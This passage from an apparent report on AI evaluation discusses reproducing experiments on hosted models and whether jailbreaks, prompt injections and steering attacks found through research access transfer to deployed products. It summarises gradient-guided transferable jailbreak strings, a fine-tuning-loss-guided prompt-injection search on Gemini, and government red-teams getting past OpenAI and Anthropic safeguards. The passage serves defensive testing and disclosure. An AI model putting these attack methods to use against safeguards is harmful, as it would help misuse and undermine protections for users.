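Recomputing can be quick because the checker can run a finished answer through the model in a single pass instead of generating it token by token. With a closed model, finding a checker is the harder problem. A government institute could do this using a second machine on the developer's premises. The developer's own staff could also catch mistakes, but outsiders would still have to trust the company.

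### Repeating an experiment on a hosted model

Many hosts offer version-pinned endpoints, which are supposed to keep serving the same model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. Two teams could then confirm that they had tested the same version, if the host assigned the identifiers honestly. The host may still change the software that runs the model, so even a pinned model may not give exactly the same answers twice.

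A second team should therefore usually judge a repeated result by whether it differs from the original by more than chance and ordinary server differences would explain, not by whether it matches exactly. On the 200-question biology test described earlier, two runs of the same unchanged model could easily differ by several points. Evaluators can make the comparison easier by recording log-probabilities at the start and end of each day, so that both teams can see whether the model changed during the work. Some of these should come from ordinary test questions, since a host could store the correct log-probabilities for a known check and return those instead.

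Hosts also retire pinned models. After OpenAI retires GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, outsiders will no longer be able to repeat published experiments on them through its API. Other researchers will still be able to check the analysis using saved prompts and answers, but they won't be able to try a new prompt or test another explanation. If an experiment used activations that the host never released, they won't have that data to check the analysis either.

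A saved script can stop working while the model is still available. An NNsight experiment from 2024 produced a graph of operations, whereas the current service runs Python code. Researchers should therefore save the library version, model configuration and random seeds along with the script. Another team can download an open model's weights and rebuild the old environment, but with a closed model, the host would have to keep the weights and software together and give the second team access. Storing a terabyte of weights is cheap compared with training the model, so the main obstacle is probably getting the host to agree.

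Until hosts offer this, a researcher can repeat a closed-model experiment on an open model and publish that version in full. Other teams could then check the method, though not the claim about the closed model. A finding can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

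### What the host learns from the evaluator

A host's logs can expose an evaluator's methods and scoring rules as well as the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the scoring rules has an incentive to build a model that merely satisfies them. A national-security test could also contain dangerous information that the evaluator doesn't want on a company's servers.

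Deeper access reveals more of the research idea to the host. A script that trains a probe on layer 40 and then steers the model along the probe's direction shows which mechanism the researcher suspects. The developer could publish the idea first, or train the model so that the probe stops working. A fine-tuning job can also reveal the worked solutions in its training data.

Logs also make identity checks easier to evade. A host that has kept an evaluator's prompts can recognise them if the evaluator sends them again and answer with the old model, even if its customers now get a different one. An evaluator could guard against this by dividing 1,000 similar questions at random and saving half for the second test. If scores are near 50%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about three points, so a change of less than about six points could be chance.

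A host needs its logs to investigate theft and misuse, so it can't switch them off. It could record the time, account and amount of data for each request in the ordinary log, and encrypt the prompts and code so that reading them requires keys from both the host and the evaluator. The evaluator would still have to trust the host not to keep an unencrypted copy.

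## Whether attacks found through research access work on the deployed product

An evaluator who has confirmed which model answered still doesn't know whether the public product has the same weaknesses. An attack developed on one target transfers if it also works on another. For example, a jailbreak might get harmful instructions out of both a research endpoint and the app that customers use. The same question applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page.

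An attack found through research access can fail on the deployed product for three reasons. The evaluator may have developed it on an open model, while the product uses a closed one. The research endpoint may run a different checkpoint of the product's model or leave out the product's system prompt. The product may also have filters, monitoring and account bans that the bare model lacks.

Models differ in how they split text into tokens, how they represent it internally and what safety training they have had. So a string of odd tokens that exploits a quirk of one model may have no effect on another.

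Even a small difference between the research and production versions can make an attack fail. Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that lowers the toy transformer's second activation from 2 to 0.9. The logits become 2, 1 and 1.8, so "Paris" narrowly beats "Sorry". If the production system prompt raises that activation by 0.5, the logit for "Sorry" rises to 2.8 and the model refuses again. A search that stops at its first success tends to find prompts that succeed by small margins like this one. If the endpoint runs a helpful-only version, the evaluator may not have needed an attack, and the prompts that worked are weak evidence about a model trained to refuse.

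The gap between model and product varies by product. Hurel and colleagues point out that one model can be part of many systems with different risks, and Anthropic tests prompt injection separately on several of its product surfaces. A filter may block the prompt or the answer, and monitoring may catch the attack hours later. OpenAI says its filters for GPT-5.6 include classifiers that read the model's activations, so a prompt may have to get past something like a probe as well as the model's own refusals.

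The product may also treat some users differently from others. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, refuses more kinds of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An attack that works from an evaluator's trusted account could therefore fail from a higher-risk one.

### Why users can't send an attack on activations

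Users of a deployed product can send text, images and files, but they can't steer the model by adding a vector to its activations. Steering may reveal that a model knows how to make a poison. It doesn't show that any prompt would get the model to explain how, because text can produce only some of the activations that steering can.

The weakness still matters if someone steals the weights, since the thief could steer the model too. It can also guide a search for a prompt that produces a similar internal change, and a user could send that prompt.

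A steering vector is also unlikely to work on a different model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* with two models that give identical answers but represent them differently inside. For example, the toy transformer could have a twin whose first activation tracks refusal and whose second tracks knowledge, the reverse of the original. If the columns of its weight table are swapped too, the twin gives the same answer to every prompt, so any text attack that works on one model works on the other.

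Steering with the vector (0, −2) has opposite effects on the original model and its twin. In the original, it removes the refusal, as before. In the twin, it changes the activations from (2, 1) to (2, −1). The logits become −2, −1 and 4, so the twin refuses 99% of the time.

In general, suppose that a model's score is *w* · *a*, where *a* is its list of activations, and that a matrix *Q* converts the twin's activations into the original's. Adding a vector *δ* changes the original's score by *w* · *δ* and the twin's by *w* · (*Qδ*). If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions and *δ* is the strongest attack of its size on the original, the average size of its effect on the twin, as a share of its effect on the original, is about

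√(2/(π*H*)).

For a width of 8,192, this is less than 1%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. Real models that learned from similar data won't be random rotations of each other, so this calculation only illustrates the problem. But Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks on the images usually transferred between classifiers, while attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer.

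They also attacked language models with "soft prompts", sequences of 80 input vectors that don't have to match any words. These mostly failed on other models of the same width, though Gupta and colleagues report that such attacks can transfer if the models' representations are closely aligned. Two checkpoints of one model probably are. A steering vector from a research endpoint might therefore work on the production weights, and the product is protected mainly because its interface doesn't let users insert one.

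### Transfer from open models to closed ones

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used gradient-guided prompt search on open models to find strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests. They reported that some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT. If such strings worked on every model, attackers would have little need for deep access to a closed model, because they could develop the strings on an open one.

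In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this idea on 13 open models. They measured how much each string increased the share of harmful answers, so a model didn't count as broken just because it already answered some harmful requests. Strings developed on the sets of models that had worked best in 2023 transferred inconsistently. The average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had safety training based on preferences between answers. Strings didn't transfer reliably even between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, in either direction.

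Some of these failures reflect weak attacks more than poor transfer. Strings developed directly on Llama 2 13B raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, so their failure on other models is hardly surprising. Meade and colleagues accordingly claim only that this method doesn't reliably find a transferable string, not that none exists.

They also reproduced the 2023 result on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found little transfer to GPT-4. But they drew no firm conclusions from either result, because OpenAI might have blocked the strings without telling anyone and they didn't know which filters or system prompts it used. An evaluator outside the company can see that an attack on a closed product failed, but can't tell why.

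Two studies of models that accept both text and images found that image attacks didn't seem to transfer to other models. Gupta and colleagues later developed text attacks on two such models at a time and tried them on 14 others. A single attack could work 100% of the time on one model and never on another, and attacks seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model. An evaluator who had tried only image attacks would have wrongly concluded that these models didn't share weaknesses.

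### Attacks guided by a fine-tuning service

An evaluator can avoid the gap between models by developing the attack on the target itself. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) did this with Google's Gemini models. Customers who fine-tuned the models received loss values during training, and the researchers used these values to guide a search for prompt injections.

The researchers tested 40 examples in which a document or piece of code contained an instruction that the user hadn't given. An attack succeeded only if the model followed the instruction without revealing that anything was odd. For comparison, they ran the search with random numbers in place of the losses.

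| Target | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with real losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The random search did fairly well because it could also try many variants and keep the best. The losses accounted for slightly more than half of the total improvement on each model, which is good evidence that an interface built for training can help someone attack the model that Google serves.

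The attacks developed on Gemini 1.5 Flash also worked on other Gemini models, succeeding more than 72% of the time on 1.0 Pro and more than 60% on 1.5 Pro. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash they succeeded more than 80% of the time, but so did the attacks from the random search, so the high success rate doesn't show that the losses produced unusually transferable attacks. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the newer model may be better at following instructions, including injected ones.

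The study used Google's developer interface and system prompts from a public benchmark. It didn't test a finished product, such as an email assistant with its own filters. Attacks that tried to send users to a fake password page worked on only about 10% of examples for 1.5 Flash and 20% for 1.0 Pro. The models are now several generations old.

Google had also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with automated attacks, using 15 million queries and internal access, and these revealed sensitive information only 0 to 9% of the time. But Google had looked for a single string that worked in many situations, while Labunets and colleagues developed a separate attack for each example. Their goals also differed, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but Google's low rate was clearly not a limit on what other attacks could do.

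### Testing the safeguards directly

Evaluators need access to the product's safeguards to find weaknesses in them. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute began attacking the company's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work for many harmful requests instead of just one. OpenAI gave the testers a privileged endpoint and prototypes of its safeguards, and switched off account bans for them.

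This work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and training its classifiers further. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone would have missed these flaws.

According to OpenAI, near the end of the work the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get a universal attack past the whole system, and it set off many moderation flags while developing the attack. A real attacker would probably have been banned. This suggests that the public product was harder to attack than the test version. But a ban is a weaker obstacle for someone who can open new accounts or do most of the development elsewhere.

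CAISI, the UK institute's American counterpart, tested ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws. At first its team thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. This would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

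According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes also tested the classifiers that guard Claude models. Anthropic gave them versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded and let them see the classifiers' scores. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it as Anthropic added protections. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these, but it redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

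The two companies' posts give no success rates except CAISI's 50%, so readers can't tell how much harder the products became to attack. The evaluators support the companies' main points. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work required in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the testing led to concrete security improvements.

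### What the 2026 jailbreak tests measure

OpenAI ran the main jailbreak tests in Astra's system card on the model alone, without the production safeguards. The card says these tests measure only one layer of protection, so their scores don't show how often an attack on ChatGPT would succeed.

One test of Astra used a fixed set of prompts that attack programs had written to break earlier GPT models, so it partly tested whether attacks transfer between models. If a prompt that worked on an older model fails on Astra, Astra may be more robust, or the prompt may have depended on a quirk of the older model. Half the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data. Memorisation is therefore a less likely explanation when those prompts fail, but they still weren't designed for Astra.

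OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test in the system card accounts for repeated attempts by letting an attack program respond to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it resists every one of a fixed number of attempts. A success rate is hard to interpret without that number. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, the model would resist a single attempt 99% of the time but all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

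### From 100 attacks to four

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator finds 100 attacks that work on a research endpoint. When the evaluator tries them on the production checkpoint with its system prompt, 40 still work. The product's filters block 36 of those, which leaves four attacks that work on the product.

Monitoring could reduce the danger further. Suppose the developer bans an account after its filters block five prompts, and ordinary refusals don't count toward the five. An attacker who sends the same 100 prompts in random order has about a 43% chance of finding one that works before the ban. A second account raises the chance to about 70%. An evaluator exempt from bans would find all four prompts that work.

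A developer could reasonably find the 96 failures reassuring. Real attackers face the same obstacles, and most can't see classifier scores or switch off one layer at a time. In biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help tailored to each problem. So four isolated successes might not be enough for a dangerous project.

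But the evaluator in this example only resent old attacks. Suppose an attacker rewrites the 60 that failed on the production version and gets half of them working, so that 70 attacks reach the filters. If the attacker also adapts them to the filters and 30% get through, 21 attacks work on the same product instead of four. The governments' testers adapted their attacks in a similar way. Anthropic says the testers built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

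If an attack found through research access fails on the deployed product, that is weak evidence of safety unless the attackers had a serious chance to adapt it. In a better test, the evaluator would first check that the attack still works on the endpoint, then add the production system prompt, the filters and the monitoring, one at a time. If the attack stops working when the filters are added, the evaluator knows what to work on next, and the developer knows that safety depends on those filters. The results should include the number of attempts, hours spent and flags raised.

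Even if none of the 100 attacks worked on the product, the success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That limit wouldn't apply to new kinds of attack or to flaws that exist only in the product, like the ones CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. An evaluator who starts from the endpoint should also spend some time attacking the product from scratch.

### Reporting an attack and waiting for a fix

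Labunets and colleagues told Google about their attack on 18 November 2024, and Google limited it in early April 2025, about four and a half months later. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found within one business day. One likely reason for the difference is that honest customers also use the information that helped the attackers. Google restricted some training settings so that users could no longer match a reported loss to a particular input. An evaluator may want to do that matching too, to see which examples a model handles poorly.

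Evaluators and developers should agree in advance how long the developer has to fix a problem and what the evaluator can publish if the problem isn't fixed in time. A public report could give the model version, date, active safeguards, number of attempts and success rate without including prompts that work. OpenAI similarly leaves details useful to attackers out of Astra's system card and keeps them in an internal safeguards report. That is sensible, but readers have to trust OpenAI's conclusion unless an outside evaluator can check the internal report.

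Other companies may also need a warning. Text attacks sometimes transfer between models, so a confidentiality agreement with one developer shouldn't prevent an evaluator from alerting another. Cyber tests can also uncover flaws in ordinary software. During Astra's tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and other products. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and left the product names out of the system card because some systems might still be vulnerable.

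### Testing again after a fix

A developer can make an attack fail by blocking its exact wording. To check for this, an evaluator could write 20 variants of an attack, give the developer ten and keep the other ten for the retest. If the fix stops all ten disclosed variants but only two of the withheld ones, it is too narrow. The evaluator should hand over the withheld variants straight after the retest, since keeping them back longer would leave users exposed.

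The retest should also include harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra's safety score for the most severe prompts was 0.998, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for not refusing harmless prompts was slightly lower, 0.978 against 0.989. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, but a developer that ran only the attacks wouldn't have noticed the increase in refusals.

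Later changes to the product can reopen an old weakness or create a new one. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends new tests after significant changes, such as added tools or a new fine-tuning interface, and when outsiders discover new ways around safeguards. When the paper was written, before the institute changed its name in 2025, the institute could run light automated tests in a few days, while its most thorough tests could take several weeks. A developer that updates its product often could rerun stored attacks after each update and bring in experts for larger changes. OpenAI already checks new models, including Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

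Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can find problems between these tests. According to Anthropic, public bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. OpenAI's bounty programme for GPT-5.5 lets selected researchers submit universal jailbreaks, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*. Researchers who attack the live product can see directly whether their attacks work on it.

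### Storing attacks that still work

A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to a thief, especially before the developer fixes the flaws. Hurel and colleagues base their recommended controls on principles such as keeping as little data as possible and limiting access to people who need it. Deleting the whole collection would satisfy these principles, but then nobody could rerun the attacks after an update.

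An evaluator could instead encrypt the prompts, give the key to a few people and set a date for deciding whether to keep the prompts. A separate record could list the version tested, the settings and the result, so that other staff could follow the history of a flaw without seeing the attack. The evaluator can delete the model's harmful answers, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, once someone has scored and checked them, because a retest needs the prompt and the scoring rules but not the old answers.
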